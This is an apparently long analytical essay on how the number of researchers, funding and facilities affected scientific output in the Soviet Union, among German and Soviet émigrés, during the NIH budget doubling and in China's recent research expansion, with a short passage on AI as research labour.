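Foreign evidence did much to discredit Lysenko because few people inside the country could safely contradict him. More biologists would not have helped as long as they had to accept his doctrine, and those who trained under it had much to unlearn. In 1985, American scientists still rated Soviet biology well behind their own, although they admired some specialised work on proteins. Soviet biology is a poor test of how much the shortage of equipment mattered, because the field lacked modern instruments and had also lost a generation of geneticists.

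### What the priority programmes had

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, helped by espionage, and launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. In 1949 its scientific workforce was only about a tenth of its later size, and in 1961 it was still less than a third. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov, whom Silva Neto (2016) discusses in *The Cold War and Western Perspectives on Soviet Science*, calls it a paradox that the worst decades of Stalin's rule were also a period of great scientific progress, arguably the greatest in Russia since Peter the Great.

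The military programmes had first claim on the materials, instruments and graduates that ordinary institutes lacked. They also had a customer who wanted the result and could order factories to produce it. American wartime research had similar advantages under the Office of Scientific Research and Development. These advantages mattered more in the Soviet Union, because civilian researchers there could not buy what they needed on a market. Even a small military contract could give an Academy institute access to better equipment, which its scientists also used for their own research.

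The gas industry illustrates the gap. Soviet pipelines needed large compressors to move gas from Siberia to Europe. A civilian factory worked for years on a 25-megawatt model but never made a reliable one. The most successful large compressor used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. Gas was one of the government's highest civilian priorities at the time, but it still came after defence.

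The historian Slava Gerovich found that Soviet rocket engineers often remembered the oppression of Stalin's time fondly and credited it with teaching them personal responsibility, but these are the memories of people who survived and succeeded. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, spent years as a prisoner, which can only have delayed the programme.

The Soviet Union could not give priority to all of its science, because a programme gets the best graduates and instruments only if others go without. The bomb and the rockets therefore do not show what a million researchers could have done with the same support. Some priority programmes also failed, including the attempt to land people on the Moon, which the government kept secret for two decades.

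Other successes, such as those in mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment, depended less on privileged supplies. In physics, Soviet scientists were often the first to propose ideas that Western laboratories then developed further. The CIA lists as examples the tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion; the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast; and a method for correcting the distortion of light in the atmosphere. Because other countries used these ideas, Soviet productivity figures understate what Soviet researchers contributed to the world.

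Lasers had a similar history. The Soviet physicists Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Charles Townes for work that led to the laser, but Graham points out that Russia had only 1 to 1.5 percent of the world laser market by 2000. Silva Neto objects that sales are a bad measure for an economy in which the state paid for lasers, built them and used most of them, often in secret. The objection is fair for the Soviet period, but the figure is better evidence of how few Soviet lasers had become products that could be sold once markets opened.

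### Graham on freedom and money

Graham thinks the Soviet way of organising research worked fairly well where talented scientists were in charge, as in theoretical physics and mathematics, but failed where second-rate people were in charge, as in biology for much of the period. A system with several independent sources of money depends less on having talented people in charge, because a researcher rejected by one funder can try another.

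Graham is more critical of what happened after a discovery. In the lecture *Why Does Russia Have So Much Trouble Modernizing?*, Graham describes the country's attempts, beginning with Peter the Great, to catch up by importing technology. Graham says in an interview that Russian leaders have very often believed that the problem is the technology itself. The evidence on factories supports this criticism, since having more inventors in the country will not lead managers to adopt more inventions if they lose their bonus by doing so.

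In a 1998 book on the Russian experience, Graham also asked whether science needs political freedom or financial support more, and concluded that money matters more. The Soviet state severely persecuted scientists but funded science generously, and much of that science was excellent. Genetics was the clear exception, because the state banned the field's central theory and more money could not have made up for that. Restrictions on freedom also did less severe harm elsewhere, since researchers who could not travel or copy a paper wasted part of their funding. Still, events in the 1990s gave Graham's view some support. Russian scientists gained their freedom but lost most of their funding, and thousands left the country.

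## Scientists lost and gained: Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1990s

Germany lost Jewish scientists to other countries in the 1930s, and Russia lost scientists to emigration in the 1990s. Economists have studied both migrations closely because they can measure the effect of added researchers better this way than from national trends.

Governments and companies usually hire scientists where they expect progress, so when a field grows and advances quickly, the new scientists may have caused the advance, or the field's prospects may have attracted them. In a forced or sudden migration, political events determine how many scientists move and when. Some fields then receive many newcomers and others hardly any, so economists can compare the two groups of fields before and after, as Gross and Sampat did with wartime research clusters.

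Émigrés can still choose promising fields once they arrive. To reduce this problem, economists sort fields by what the scientists worked on before they had any reason to expect to leave.

### German Jewish chemists and American patents

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of all civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. It extended the order to Austria after annexing the country in 1938. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

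Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, examined whether Americans then invented more in the émigrés' fields. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they discover, whereas many émigré physicists worked in secret on the atomic bomb. They compared 60 patent classes in which the émigrés had patented with 106 in which other German and Austrian chemists had patented but the émigrés had not. They left the émigrés' own patents out of the count.

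| American patents per class and year | 1920 to 1932 | 1933 to 1970 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 | 138 |
| Comparison classes | 218 | 249 | 30 |

Patenting thus rose by about 108 patents a year more in the émigré classes than in the comparison classes. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each technology, Moser and colleagues put the effect at 75 patents, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes. Patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel before 1933. The gap then opened slowly and was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s. Weighting patents by later citations gives an increase of 34 percent, so the additional patents do not seem to have been minor.

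The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also looked at patent classes in which any dismissed chemist had patented before 1933, wherever the chemist later went. American patenting in these classes rose by 58 patents a year more than in the others, or 24 percent. But these classes were only 34 percentage points more likely than the others to include patents by émigrés to America. Dividing 58 by 0.34 gives an effect of about 170 patents a year, or 71 percent, for the émigrés themselves.

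Moser and colleagues think this estimate is higher because the émigrés ended up in less promising fields. Britain took many of the most prominent refugees, and anti-Semitism closed some American companies and fields to them. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish. But the division also triples any other difference between the two groups of classes, so 31 percent is the safer figure.

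Even an extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, although many patents count in more than one class. That is a lot for 26 professors, only 13 of whom took out American patents. The professors were part of a larger movement, which may explain some of the increase. Moser and colleagues identified 62 younger chemists who left Germany, including 34 who came to the United States and worked in the same fields as the professors. Other causes, such as wartime research money that favoured some fields, could also have contributed. When Moser and colleagues let each class follow its own earlier trend, the estimates became much less precise, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

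The additional patents came from inventors new to these fields, not from the Americans who already worked in them. About 58 more people a year entered each émigré class than would otherwise have done so, an increase of 35 percent, and three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues also followed 210,410 inventors with patents from before 1933 and found that those who had specialised in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent than the rest.

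Some newcomers learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, and 83 percent of the later ones were exclusively in émigré classes. Many of these people may have been too young to patent before 1933. However, their own later collaborators also shifted towards the émigrés' fields, which suggests that the knowledge spread through people working together. That takes time, which may be why the effect took two decades to peak.

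### People and buildings in German departments

The same dismissals show what a university loses when its scientists leave. A few years later, Allied bombing destroyed university buildings in Germany. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these two shocks to compare the importance of people and facilities, because neither the Nazis nor the bomber crews chose their targets by how promising a department's research was.

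In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered it by 0.05. (The standard deviation measures how far departments' output typically is from the average.) The damage from the bombing disappeared in the long run, but the damage from the dismissals persisted.

A university can rebuild a laboratory within a few years, but a group of good scientists is harder to replace because they help attract others. Moser and colleagues report that in Waldinger's other work, the lasting decline came from departments hiring weaker scientists than before. Colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but doctoral students suffered when they lost eminent supervisors. American research on star scientists who died found that their co-authors published much less afterwards. Scientists therefore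 seem to help their students and collaborators much more than they help others in their department.

Waldinger's comparison is good evidence that people were harder to replace than buildings, but it does not show that a country should always spend on people first. The dismissed scientists may have been better than average, in which case losing 10 percent of the staff meant losing more than 10 percent of the ability. Restoring 10 percent of a department's buildings may also cost much more or much less than hiring 10 percent more scientists. And German universities could eventually replace what the bombs destroyed, whereas Soviet institutes often could not buy equipment at all. Facilities may therefore matter much more when a department lacks something essential than when it loses a tenth of them.

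Germany also lost more than science as a whole did, because a dismissed chemist, unlike a destroyed laboratory, could still produce research in Britain or America if offered a job there.

### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

Soviet and American mathematicians worked almost separately for decades. In 1936, Soviet authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, partly for publishing his best results abroad. Soviet mathematicians then published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. The two countries came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but 0.06 for every one on statistics.

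The Soviet collapse ended this separation suddenly. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 equaled only about 1 percent of the 29,392 active American mathematicians, but they averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. In the ten most Soviet-dominated fields, the emigrants' share of papers published in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent.

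Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched the Soviet pattern. They divided mathematics into 63 fields and calculated the correlation between the share of a person's papers in each field and the share of all Soviet papers in that field. A correlation of 1 means the person had spread their work across fields exactly as the Soviets had, and 0 means no relation. Borjas and Doran then compared how much output changed after 1992 for Americans with high and low correlations.

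A mathematician with a correlation of 1 lost about 2.2 papers over the next seventeen years, relative to one with a correlation of 0. The average American published 6.8 papers in that time, so Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of about a third. But hardly anyone had a correlation near 1, and the highest among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. The actual losses are better judged from the quarter of Americans whose work most resembled the Soviets'. From 1992 to 1999, these mathematicians published 21 percent fewer papers than their earlier careers would have predicted. They also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited tenth.

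In any given year after 1992, complete overlap with Soviet work made mathematicians about 50 percent more likely to stop publishing altogether than no overlap did. The effect was by far the largest among those in their first ten years of publishing. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their own had hired a Soviet émigré, while older ones, most of whom had tenure, were no more likely to move.

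Borjas and Doran also report that people who left a department that had hired an émigré went to much weaker ones, which had published 91 percent fewer papers. This figure is misleading because it does not adjust for the strength of the first department. The strongest departments hired many of the émigrés, and almost any move from a top department is a move down. Among people who moved, those with more Soviet-like research did go to somewhat weaker departments, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that competition pushed people out of their jobs is stronger than the evidence that it pushed them into much weaker departments.

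Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés avoided the decline in highly cited work, but they did not produce more of it than before. Only 2.8 percent of American mathematicians had an émigré co-author.

### Whether total output rose

Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers American mathematicians would have published each year if the émigrés had not come, and compared that with the number both groups published.

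| Papers per year | Expected without émigrés | By Americans | By émigrés | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992 to 2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés mostly filled the gap left by the Americans they displaced. This is a fair summary of the 1990s, when the Americans' output fell short of expectations by about 600 papers a year, more than the émigrés added. The result for the longer period is less clear. Total output was 284 papers a year above expectations, with a margin of error of about 330, which is consistent both with no gain and with the émigrés' 432 papers all being additional.

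American mathematicians might have lost ground even if no Soviet colleague had moved to the United States, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed home could now submit papers to Western journals. Borjas and Doran therefore repeated the analysis for 26 countries. Mathematicians with Soviet-like research lost more in countries that took in more émigrés, and in those whose mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, these two factors accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in the effect between countries. Ten countries is a small sample, however, and across all 26 the share was below 40 percent. Still, competition for jobs and competition for journal space both seem to have mattered.

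### Larger teams

Soviet mathematics also changed how Americans worked. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the Soviet collapse to test the "knowledge burden" hypothesis, which holds that researchers have to learn more as knowledge accumulates, so they specialise and then need partners who know the rest.

The opening of the Soviet Union added decades of unfamiliar results to some subfields of theoretical mathematics and little to others. Agrawal and colleagues found that after 1990, teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet research had been strong. They also found that mathematicians there cited more Soviet work and became more specialised, as the hypothesis predicts. Tougher competition may also have encouraged teamwork, but it would not explain why mathematicians cited more Soviet papers.

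Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper, so if three people write together what one person used to write alone, each of them gets a full paper. Teams grew most in the fields where Soviet research was strong, so the output of Americans in those fields probably fell by more than the drop in their paper counts.

### Grants for scientists who stayed

Most Soviet scientists never emigrated. Even among mathematicians, who needed no laboratory and so could work anywhere, fewer than 9 percent did. But thousands of those who stayed left science (Dezhina and Graham 2002).

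Shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed, a programme funded by the financier George Soros gave emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, using a formula to decide who qualified. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should have been very similar apart from the grant. For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and made them more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted for years.

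Other studies have usually found that grants make little difference. Ganguli attributes the contrast to how little money Soviet scientists had at the time. An American scientist with several sources of funding can often do the same research without another grant, but a Russian scientist in 1993 might have had to leave science without one.

The result applies only to scientists who barely qualified, and the best ones might have continued without help. Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science* also counted papers in an international index, so some of the increase may come from scientists switching to journals the index covered. But Waldinger's results suggest that keeping people in research is very valuable, because departments that lose good scientists can take decades to recover.

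### Why the chemists added more than the mathematicians

Established American inventors gained nothing from the émigré chemists, and established American mathematicians were worse off after the émigré mathematicians arrived. The gain in chemistry came from new inventors. Borjas and Doran's totals would not show a similar gain from new mathematicians, because they include only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990.

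But such a gain is unlikely, because new mathematicians had trouble finding work. In 1991, 12 percent of new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed, which the American Mathematical Society attributed partly to recent immigrants. Students advised by Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but they were only 3 percent of all students. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields did worse than before. Borjas and Doran roughly calculate that the losses outweighed the gains.

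The number of research jobs in mathematics hardly changed. Departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number in the leading departments fell slightly. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American universities, and all of them refused. When a department hired an émigré, it usually had one fewer position for someone else. Journals also had limited pages, so editors had to reject one paper to print another.

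Chemists were less constrained, because the patent office can grant any number of patents and a company can hire more chemists if it expects to profit from them. Jobs were scarce in the 1930s too, but the émigrés' influence grew mainly after 1940, when American industry was expanding. The number of openings may therefore explain more of the difference than the subjects themselves do.

The émigré chemists also brought knowledge that Americans lacked. Germans had dominated chemistry in the early twentieth century, and before 1933 Americans had patented less in the émigrés' fields than in the comparison fields. The Soviet mathematicians, by contrast, competed most directly with Americans who already knew the same subjects well. Americans in other fields had little use for the Soviets' results. In the ten most American-dominated fields, only 5 percent of references were to papers in Soviet-dominated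 fields.

Because the number of jobs was almost fixed, the arrival of the mathematicians mainly changed who did research rather than how many people did it. If each of the 336 émigrés had replaced one average American, the total would have risen by about 300 papers a year, since the émigrés published 432 a year and the Americans they replaced would have published about 134. Borjas and Doran's long-run estimate of the increase is 284. It is too imprecise to confirm this account, but it fits this account better than the idea that mathematicians had run out of things to discover. Because the number of researchers hardly changed, these totals are a poor guide to the parallel-effort exponent λ.

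The loss to individuals was also much larger than the loss to mathematics. When a young mathematician left research for a job on Wall Street, mathematics lost the theorems that person would have proved but gained those of the émigré who got the academic job. Judging by citations, mathematics came out about even or slightly ahead. Borjas and Doran warn that citations may miss part of the loss, since a modest theorem that nobody proved might have become the basis for an important one.

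Americans also gained access to decades of Soviet results. The share of their citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled, and they cited Soviet papers from before 1990 about 40 percent more than expected from the earlier trend. Many of those papers had long been available in translation, but Americans had seldom read them. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, helped him, because Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

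## The doubling of the American biomedical research budget, 1998 to 2003

Congress increased the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. This paid for a large expansion in biomedicine, whereas American universities had almost no extra jobs for the Soviet mathematicians who arrived earlier in the 1990s. After 2003 the NIH budget stopped growing, and many of the people who had entered the field during the boom struggled to get grants of their own.

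After inflation, the budget less than doubled. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, reports that it rose 73 percent in 2020 dollars, from $22 billion to $38 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, used a price index for biomedical research and put the increase at 66 percent. The two figures are close, so rising research costs probably absorbed only a small part of the new money.

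### How grants became laboratories

The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a project led by one scientist, who uses it to employ graduate students and postdocs (temporary researchers with doctorates). These students and postdocs do most of the laboratory work. During the doubling, the NIH raised the number and average size of its grants. The number of postdocs grew rapidly, especially the number born abroad.

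Universities had financial reasons to expand. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) explains that the NIH also reimburses universities for overheads, including overheads on the salaries that grants pay. A university could therefore add professors at little cost to itself if grants covered their pay. It could also count loan payments on new buildings among its overheads. Many of the new researchers had "soft money" posts, in which their salaries depended on winning the next grant.

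More grants also meant more graduate students, because research grants supported most of them. By 2014, American universities were awarding about 8,000 doctorates a year in the biological sciences, and the country had more than 40,000 biomedical postdocs.

A laboratory trains far more scientists than it needs to replace its head. Suppose a professor runs a laboratory for thirty years and trains one new scientist every two years. For all fifteen to run their own laboratories, the number of laboratories would have to grow 15-fold over that period, or by about 9 percent a year. The NIH budget grew slightly faster than that during the doubling, even after inflation, but no budget can grow that fast for a whole career. Many trainees take jobs in industry or government, which lowers the growth required, but Alberts and colleagues concluded that universities, government and companies together could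 not absorb all the trainees.

### When the budget stopped growing

New grants can become scarce even if the budget does not shrink, because most of each year's money goes to projects that began earlier. Suppose every grant runs for four years and the budget at first pays for 100 grants at a time. The budget grows by 10 percent a year for five years, then stays flat.

| Year | Grants the budget can support | Grants that have just ended | New grants |
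|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 110 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 121 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 | 133 | 25 | 37 |
| 4 | 146 | 25 | 38 |
| 5 | 161 | 35 | 50 |
| 6 | 161 | 36 | 36 |

In year 6, the number of new grants falls by more than a quarter, although the budget has not shrunk. If 30 percent of applications succeeded in year 5 and the number of applications rose by 10 percent in year 6, the success rate would drop to 20 percent.

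The actual decline was about this large. Berg (2026) reports in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that the success rate for research project grants fell from over 30 percent to 20 percent or less within a couple of years of the doubling's end. Freeman and Van Reenen report that by 2007 the budget bought 10.9 percent less biomedical research than at its peak, and Alberts and colleagues put the loss by 2014 at 25 percent or more. The NIH kept the real value of each award steady from 2003 to 2006 and cut the number of new awards by 20 percent. It also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 percent.

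Grant applications grew fastest just after the doubling, when the people it had attracted were looking for their own funding. Established scientists also applied more often as their chances fell, because they had laboratories to keep open. By 2007, they were submitting about two proposals for every award they won. Freeman and Van Reenen expect low success rates to drive people out of research eventually, but in the short run the low rates led to more applications.

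Berg, who ran an NIH institute while funding was tight, compared success rates for grant applications with NIH budgets from 1990 onwards. Success rates tended to be lower in years when the inflation-adjusted budget was larger (a correlation of −0.49), but they closely followed the budget per application (0.89).

Scientists also became independent later in life. On average, they received their first R01 at age 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Those aged 35 or younger won 22 percent of grants in 1980 and 3 percent in 2005. A shortage of grants explains at most part of this, because the average age was still 38 in 1995 (NIH 2026) and rose by almost five years over the next decade, most of which came before the squeeze. Freeman and Van Reenen mainly blame longer postdocs and the advantages that older scientists have in winning grants. The trend began before the doubling and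 continued through it.

### The case for gradual growth

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crisis with the accelerator model, which economists use to show why investment fluctuates more than sales. When demand rises, firms buy machines until they have enough, then cut their purchases even if demand stays high. In research, newly hired scientists are the equivalent of new machines. A laboratory that has finished expanding needs few new people, but the students it attracted during the expansion are still in training.

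Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that the cost of expanding rises more than proportionately with speed. If the annual cost rises with the square of the speed, spreading the same expansion over ten years instead of five halves the total cost of adjustment. But society then waits longer for the results, and they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes worth the extra cost.

Freeman and Van Reenen's evidence on research output is weaker. American laboratories published steadily more biomedical papers after 1999, but the increase did not speed up much. Biomedicine's share of American scientific articles did not grow between 1995 and 2005, although its share of the basic research budget did. But nobody can observe how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and Freeman and Van Reenen say only that the data are consistent with a gradual increase having achieved more.

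They recommend that universities put part of each grant into a reserve to support researchers when budgets level off. They would also favour a young scientist over an equally good older one, because the younger scientist has more years to use what is learned from the project.

### What Alberts and colleagues would change

Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus traced the trouble to an assumption, held since the Second World War, that American biomedical research would keep growing rapidly. When the rapid growth stopped, they wrote, scientists spent too much time on grant applications and too little on experiments. Reviewers preferred projects that were sure to produce results, and young researchers stayed close to the topics of their postdocs.

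The figures on grants and jobs support the claim that the field was overcrowded. The claim that competition made researchers more timid rests mostly on the four scientists' observations and conversations. If they are right, competition may explain part of the fall in medicine's research productivity, since a biologist who spends a third of the year on failed proposals still counts as a full researcher.

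Students soon turned to other subjects after the physics job crisis of 1970, but biomedical training did not contract in the same way. Alberts and colleagues point to the appeal of the research itself and to foreign applicants, who still had better options in American laboratories than at home. Laboratories also relied on trainees' labor, so their demand for students depended little on how many jobs were available to graduates.

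"Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws" (2014) supported larger budgets but warned that the system would quickly absorb any increase and then need another. It proposed that Congress plan research budgets five years ahead and that the NIH gradually stop paying professors' full salaries. Fellowships and training grants would replace research grants as the main support for students, which would let the government limit the number of students. Laboratories would employ more permanent staff scientists and pay postdocs better. The paper acknowledged that these changes would make each piece of research more expensive and laboratories smaller.

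About thirty scientific leaders who discussed the proposals agreed on the problems but not on the solutions, according to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*. The plan to train fewer doctoral students was especially controversial. It would improve the odds for each trainee, but established scientists would lose much of the cheap labour their laboratories depend on.

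### Patents from NIH grants

The money may still have been useful despite the crowding. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, estimated how many company patents result from NIH funding. Since the NIH may favour promising fields, they looked for differences in funding that were due to luck.

Panels of scientists, each covering one topic, score the applications, and the NIH ranks each application within its panel. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, then funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. If chance decided which of these succeeded, each research area (one topic applied to one group of diseases) should get funding for about half of its applications in this band. An area with four might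 get funding for three, or only one. They called the difference between actual and expected funding a windfall, and compared later patenting in areas with larger and smaller windfalls, adjusting for the reviewers' scores.

An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The margin of error is wide, from about zero to 5.4 patents. A more precise comparison that does not rely on luck in funding gives 3.6. The count includes patents that do not cite NIH-funded papers, so it would have shown a loss if public money had merely displaced companies' own research. More than half of the added patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

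Ten percent more NIH funding for a research area raised the number of related company patents by about 4 percent overall, and the number that cited NIH-funded research by about 7 percent. These figures are not estimates of the parallel-effort exponent λ, because the patents also depend on companies' own spending. Doubling NIH funding alone would not double them even if NIH-funded researchers never duplicated one another's work.

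The patents are also hard to value. In one calculation, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million of NIH money leads to about $23 million in drug sales. But companies must spend heavily on development before selling a drug, and sales do not measure improvements in health or unpatented knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues decline to give a rate of return.

The inventions also take a long time to appear. Only about 20 percent of grants from the early 1980s had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. Freeman and Van Reenen wrote five years after the doubling ended, too early to see most of the inventions it may have led to.

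Still, the patent study cannot show that doubling the budget in five years was wise. Scientists in a research area that receives a small windfall have already written their proposals and can hire people from other areas. When every area expands at once, laboratories all compete for the same people and space. An extra grant can therefore be well worth its cost even if a sudden doubling of the budget is a wasteful way to fund more grants.

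Azoulay and colleagues also found that, among funded grants near the funding cutoff, a better rank did not predict more papers or patents. Proposals just below the cutoff were probably about as good as those just above it. If so, the low success rates after 2003 left good projects unfunded, and biomedicine was not short of ideas worth funding.

### Grants in 2025 and 2026

The NIH budget has almost regained its 2003 purchasing power, but the grant success rate stayed near 20 percent for two decades. The rate then fell from 21.3 percent in 2023 to 18.5 percent in 2024 and 13.0 percent in 2025, according to NIH (2026). AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won R01 grants dropped from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025.

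The NIH contributed to this drop by paying for more multi-year projects in full at the start. Applications also increased, but overcrowding was not the main reason. A four-year grant paid up front uses as much of one year's budget as four grants paid annually. The Association of American Medical Colleges estimates in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) that the share of newly awarded project grants paid this way rose from 10 percent in 2024 to 25 percent in 2025. New and renewed awards of all kinds fell by 19 percent in 2025, then recovered in 2026 to within 2 percent of their 2024 number. The NIH spent its whole research budget in both years, but the delays and uncertainty still led universities to cut staff and graduate places.

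Researchers now get their first R01-type grant at a median age of about 42, and NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) describes this as a plateau. The agency funded 1,648 early-career investigators in 2026, which was the most on record and 25 percent above the ten-year average, but only slightly more than the 1,609 it funded in 2022 (NIH, 2026).

### Research labour that needs no career

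Much of the harm after 2003 arose because scientists train for years and then need decades of work. Some spent their thirties waiting for a first grant. AI systems would avoid this problem, because a laboratory could run more copies of a model when it had money and fewer when it did not, without training each copy separately.

Laboratory space would still take time to build. The accelerator model applies even more directly to buildings and computers than to people, because economists developed it for physical capital. Universities or companies that borrowed to build data centres and automated laboratories would owe the money even if research budgets stopped growing, as medical schools did after 2003.

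AI could make review a tighter bottleneck. Applications outgrew the budget even though each proposal takes a scientist a lot of time to write, and AI could write proposals with almost no effort from scientists. Senior scientists were already reluctant to sit on review panels in 2014. AI reviewers could read more proposals, but if even expert rankings are poor predictors of which projects near the cutoff will succeed, faster reading would not improve the choice much.

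Human careers would still matter as long as people run the laboratories. Future laboratory heads learn the work as students and postdocs. If AI took over most of that work, the postdoc glut would shrink, but there might also be fewer people able to judge the AI's work.

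## China: the largest recent expansion

China employs more people in research than any other country. Its R&D personnel grew from 5.24 million full-time equivalents in 2020 to 7.95 million in 2025, according to *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), which summarises an official report. That is 8.7 percent a year, close to the Soviet rate before 1970 but from a much larger base. The increase of 2.7 million people is larger than the Soviet Union's entire scientific workforce in 1986, which was 1.5 million. Over the same five years, Chinese R&D spending rose from 2.44 to 3.93 trillion yuan, or from 2.36 to 2.80 percent of GDP.

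R&D personnel include technicians and support staff, so China has considerably fewer researchers than these totals. The number of effective researchers probably grew more slowly than the number of personnel, because spending per full-time equivalent rose by only about 6 percent in five years, from 466,000 to 494,000 yuan. If the pay of skilled workers rose by 5 percent a year, for example, the number of effective researchers grew by 26 percent, half as much as the number of personnel.

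Most of this workforce develops products. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) reports that 81 percent of R&D spending went to experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to create or substantially improve products and processes. Applied research received 12 percent and basic research 7 percent. Companies did 78 percent of R&D and universities 8 percent. Basic research reached 7.08 percent of R&D spending in 2025, according to the bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Spending on basic research was about 0.2 percent of GDP. Charts in *An Assessment of China's Innovative Capacity* (Ates and Jeon, 2025) show about 0.5 percent for the United States and 0.7 percent for South Korea.

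The expansion began in the late 1990s, when the government told universities to admit many more students. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, report that the number of universities rose from 753 in 2000 to 1,805 in 2017, while their research staff grew by 69 percent. Public research funding grew about tenfold, so the average academic had far more money to work with. The state also paid for 46,347 students to study abroad in 2017, up from 7,564 in 2000. By 2025, Chinese institutions were awarding 1.17 million graduate degrees a year.

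### Papers and citations

China's share of the articles in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2018. Its share rose just as much in the best journals, so the growth was not only in weak papers. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 461 journals that rank in the top tenth of their fields by citations and found that China's share of their articles rose from 1.1 percent in 2000 to 25.8 percent in 2021.

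The share of China's papers that are among the 1 percent most cited in the world also rose steadily, but it remained below the United States' share in 2020, according to Ates and Jeon. Because China publishes more papers, it could still produce more of these highly cited papers in total.

Citations are a poor guide to quality, however, if researchers favour work from their own country. In the leading journals, 57.2 percent of the citations to Chinese articles came from China, whereas 37.1 percent of the citations to American articles came from the United States. Some of this is simply due to size, because a country with many authors supplies many citations. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated how many citations one would expect if nationality made no difference:

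expected citations to country A from country B = all citations to country A × country B's share of the world's papers

Chinese researchers wrote about 15 percent of the world's papers in this period, so one would expect about 15 percent of the citations to Chinese articles to come from China. The actual share was 42.3 percentage points higher, an excess that Qiu and colleagues call "home bias." Every country they examined had some, but the next highest figures were 23.2 points for Iran and India, and the United States had 15.9. China's home bias was the largest in 18 of 20 fields. It was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and has grown since, so the recent boom does not fully explain it.

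To correct for home bias, Qiu and colleagues counted foreign citations in full and reduced home citations to the expected number. This removes about three-quarters of China's home citations and lowers its citation total for 2000 to 2021 from 16.9 million to just under 10 million. China's rank falls from second to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

This ranking covers more than two decades, so it is a poor measure of where China stands now. In 2000, China published hardly anything in these journals, and older articles have had more time to collect citations. A country that caught up with the United States in 2020 would still be far behind in the total.

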